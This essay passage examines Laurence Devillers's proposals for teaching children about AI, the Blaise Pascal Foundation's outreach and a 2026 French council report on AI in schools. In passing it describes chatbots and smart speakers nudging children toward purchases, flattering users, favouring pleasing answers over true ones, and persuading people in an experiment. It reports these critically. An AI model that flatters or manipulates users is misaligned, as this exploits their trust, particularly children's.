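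There is a good case for setting different limits for different ages. A three-year-old loses very little by growing up without a talking toy, so even weak evidence of harm may justify keeping such toys away from children that young. A ban for sixteen-year-olds would need much stronger evidence, because a chatbot may be useful to them, for instance in learning.

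## What does she want schools to teach about AI?

Devillers wants people to learn how AI systems work, how to expose the systems' limits in conversation, where their own data go and who profits. She does not think everyone has to learn to code. Her questions about data and profit have held up better than her advice on exposing a system's limits. There is still little evidence that understanding a chatbot protects a child from its influence.

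### Self-defence without coding

In the 2020 podcast that April transcribed, Devillers said people should know how to interact with talking machines, and that this understanding would serve as a defence. She added that this did not require everyone to code.

That seems sensible. A pupil can learn to program a quiz without learning what a smart speaker does with a recording, and asking who receives that recording takes no coding skill. But pupils need some idea of how a machine learns from examples, because that explains both why a chatbot sounds fluent and why it can be wrong.

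After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the radio station France Culture broadcast a programme about what it meant for schools. mlfmonde's *Communauté d'apprentissage* (2023), a set of slides for teachers in a network of French schools abroad, quotes Devillers from the programme. She accepted that ChatGPT might be better than people at syntax and vocabulary, but she doubted that what it said was right. She said teachers could challenge children on this and teach them to "detect what is improbable".

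A history teacher could follow this advice by handing out a chatbot's account of the French Revolution and asking the class to mark it. This is a good exercise, but it doesn't settle what to do about a pupil who has the chatbot write an essay at home. Oudeyer (2024), in *IA générative, société et éducation*, reports a pilot survey from June 2024 in which more than 90 per cent of pupils in their first year of lycée, aged about 15, had already used generative AI to help with homework.

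Devillers doesn't say in the podcast or the radio remark at what age lessons should begin, or offer a plan for training teachers. She agrees with Tisseron that smart speakers are not for children under six, but that is about using them, and a young child could learn about a speaker without talking to one.

### Her lesson and her play

On 14 December 2023 Devillers gave a lesson on generative AI to secondary-school pupils in Varna, Bulgaria, and at two French lycées, in Décines-Charpieu and Rezé. The organisers broadcast the lesson and the discussion, which together lasted an hour and a half. According to their summary in the lesson handout, she covered the history of AI and its uses in medicine, industry and ecology. She treated fear of AI as a pose and named three safeguards: legislation, industrial standards and, above all, ethics.

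The pupils asked many questions about human vulnerability and whether intelligent robots might replace people. According to the organisers, she answered that a machine has no consciousness and that people always decide how to use it. This may reassure someone who fears that robots will take over the world, but it is less help to a pupil who hopes to become a translator, since a program doesn't need to be conscious for an employer to replace translators with it. The organisers' summary is short and admiring, so she may well have said more about jobs, or given practical advice that they left out.

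They also recommended that pupils read the CNPEN's opinion on generative AI, delivered on 30 June 2023. Like the committee's other opinions, it is a collective text.

She wanted to reach people outside the classroom too. In 2020 she complained that too much of the writing about robots was "scientific essays", and called for theatre and for places where artists would perform with robots. She thought involving everybody in this way would also help society decide what limits to set. She later wrote a play, *Qui a hacké Garoutzia ?* ("Who Hacked Garoutzia?"), with the computer scientists Serge Abiteboul and Gilles Dowek. It opened in Avignon in 2023, according to Polytechnique Insights, and then ran in Paris in 2023–24.

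Theatre suits the subject because a play can show someone gradually coming to trust a machine, which is hard to convey in a lecture. But people mostly choose to go to the theatre, so the children who most need to hear about chatbots may not be in the audience.

### The Blaise Pascal Foundation

The foundation that Devillers chairs pays for outreach in mathematics and computing, mainly for young people. The CNRS and the University of Lyon set it up in 2016, and the computing research institute Inria joined them in 2019. According to *Fondation Blaise Pascal* (2021), an article in the bulletin of the French computing society, the foundation had an annual budget of 250,000 euros and had given more than 1 million euros to 258 projects, which had reached more than 2 million people. The projects included clubs, summer schools, exhibitions and plays.

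That comes to about 50 cents a person, so unless other funders paid for most of it, the typical contact must have been brief. The figures are from before Devillers became president, since Abiteboul still held the post in November 2021.

Raising awareness of responsible and ethical digital technology is one of the foundation's four missions, but most of its large programmes try to attract pupils to mathematics and computing. In one of its main programmes, "1 scientifique – 1 classe : Chiche !", run with Inria, the CNRS and the education ministry, scientists visit classes of 15-year-olds to talk about their research. A more recent project, described in INCLUDE's *Camp BioMaths* (2026), had a similar aim. It was a five-day camp in October 2025 that combined mathematics with biology and aimed to widen opportunity. These projects are worthwhile, but they do not teach every child to question a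 chatbot.

The foundation pays particular attention to girls. In 2016 women held only 12 per cent of university professorships in mathematics and 19 per cent in computing, according to the 2021 article. With two associations, Animath and Femmes & Mathématiques, the foundation supports girls-only days that challenge stereotypes about digital careers. A white paper by Fondation Blaise Pascal (2023) and the technology company Sopra Steria adds mentoring by women, training for teachers and work with boys.

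Devillers has complained that men write most of the code for machines that speak with women's voices, and recruiting girls partly addresses this. It is a slow remedy, since a 15-year-old who went to one of these days in 2021 is only about 20 now.

The article lists evaluation among the foundation's tasks, especially of the effect on equal opportunities, but the results it gives are sums of money and numbers of people and projects. A better measure would be how many of the girls who attended a girls' day went on to study computing, compared with similar girls who applied but didn't get a place. Without that comparison, a girls' day that attracts girls who already like mathematics will look successful even if it has no effect.

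The foundation's donors include Google for Education. Nothing suggests that Google influenced what the projects teach, but Devillers teaches pupils to ask who profits, and they could fairly ask that about Google's support for the foundation.

### The 2026 report on AI in schools

In 2026 CIANum, France's council on AI, published a report on primary and secondary schools that is separate from the November report on protecting users. The report draws on nearly 50 hearings with teachers, researchers, companies and unions. It found that pupils use chatbots on a massive scale outside the classroom and that both pupils and teachers mostly hide it. It describes leaving children alone with these tools as the greatest risk.

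Their remedy is a "dual education". In some lessons pupils would work with AI tools that suit teaching, under a trained teacher, and in others they would work without AI so that they master the basics themselves. The eleven recommendations include:

- teaching about AI from primary school onwards
- a national programme to train teachers
- new ways of assessing pupils
- a national label for "Socratic" applications, which guide a pupil with questions
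- a consensus conference on age limits

Devillers and the council both want pupils to use AI critically, and neither relies on pupils alone. The council would have someone evaluate every AI product that pupils encounter, and Devillers similarly wants to press manufacturers for transparency. But the council's report covers in much more detail how schools should use AI for ordinary lessons, while Devillers talks mainly about how users can protect themselves. The council leaves age limits to its conference, whereas Devillers has agreed to one for smart speakers.

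They also worry about different dangers. Devillers fears manipulation, and in 2023 she wanted children to look for a chatbot's errors. The council thinks the public debate dwells too much on errors and too little on superficial learning, in which a pupil finishes the work without taking much in. An accurate chatbot makes this worse, because a pupil can copy out a perfect answer, find no errors in it and learn nothing.

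The council is also more concrete than Devillers about teachers, and her proposals need that detail. Citing the OECD, it says that in 2024 France had trained its teachers in using AI less than any other member country. A teacher who has never used a chatbot will struggle to run even the exercise with the French Revolution. Lucas (2025), in *Pour une éducation à la pluralité des altérités et des attachements numériques*, also argues for AI education inside and outside school, and warns that schools lack the money and resources for it. One visit from a scientist or a broadcast lesson from Devillers cannot make up for that shortage.

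### Does understanding protect children?

In 2020, Devillers advised leading a machine on until it said something absurd, which could reveal that it was a machine or show that it was unreliable. A child who opens ChatGPT knowing what it is hardly needs the first kind of help. It still matters that the child can tell when the machine is unreliable, but absurd answers are now a poor guide to reliability.

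Oudeyer explains why. Developers train a language model by hiding parts of a huge number of texts and adjusting the model to fill the gaps better. Human graders then score its answers, and the developers adjust it again to earn higher scores. This training favours answers that are likely and that people like, which are often but not always true. The model's mistakes therefore tend to look plausible. If a chatbot dates a treaty to 1748 instead of 1763, the sentence still looks plausible, and only a child who knows the date or looks it up will notice.

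In March 2025, Oudeyer could still point out that models which passed university exams sometimes failed at primary-school arithmetic. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a computer proof checker and its library, certified the proof in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). A 2026 model may still get a school question wrong, but a ten-year-old will find its mistakes much harder to catch. The exercise could backfire, because a class that spends an hour looking for errors and finds none may reasonably conclude that the chatbot deserves their trust.

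Teachers would do better to have pupils check answers against an independent source, whether or not the answers look odd. Checking requires some knowledge of the subject, which is a good argument for the council's lessons without AI.

Even a child who is good at checking facts may be influenced. The children in the school experiment followed the speaker's suggestions, apparently without taking it for a person. Openness doesn't seem to protect adults either. In the November 2026 experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, the chatbot that argued openly moved opinions far more than the one that argued in secret. This result should be read with care, since it isn't foolish to change your mind after hearing a good argument, but it does show that a machine can persuade people without hiding its purpose.

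If talking machines hurry people into answering by intuition, as Devillers's account of nudges suggests, a child may know how a smart speaker works but not think of it when making a choice. Lessons would then help most when they lead children to decide in advance, for example, to turn off voice purchases or never to buy anything on the day a chatbot suggests it.

Knowledge probably does even less to prevent attachment, if COMETS is right that it tends to form anyway. Attachment may be like an optical illusion, in which two lines still look unequal after someone has measured them. But knowledge can still be useful, because a teenager who knows that a chatbot flatters everyone might enjoy the compliments but take its advice about a quarrel with a friend less seriously.

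Researchers could test this directly by giving AI lessons to half the classes in a group of schools, chosen at random, and some weeks later having all the children play a game with a smart speaker that makes suggestions. If the lessons protect children, those who took them should follow the speaker less often. The researchers would also have to check that the children hadn't simply become suspicious of everything, including good advice. Studies like this take time, and Oudeyer wrote in 2025 that research on how young people use generative AI, and with what effects, was still very rare. The council's 2026 report says the balance of benefits and risks is still unsettled when pupils use language models directly. Brookings' *Une nouvelle orientation pour les élèves dans un monde façonné par l'IA* (2026), the summary of a year-long study, concludes that on the present course the risks to pupils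 tend to outweigh the benefits, though there is still time to change it. It addresses its proposals to companies as well as schools.

Devillers has never relied on education alone. In the 2020 answer where she called for it, she also demanded openness from manufacturers, and the two demands depend on each other. In her pizza example, a well-taught child might think to ask whether the pizzeria had paid for the order, but the company would have to disclose the answer.
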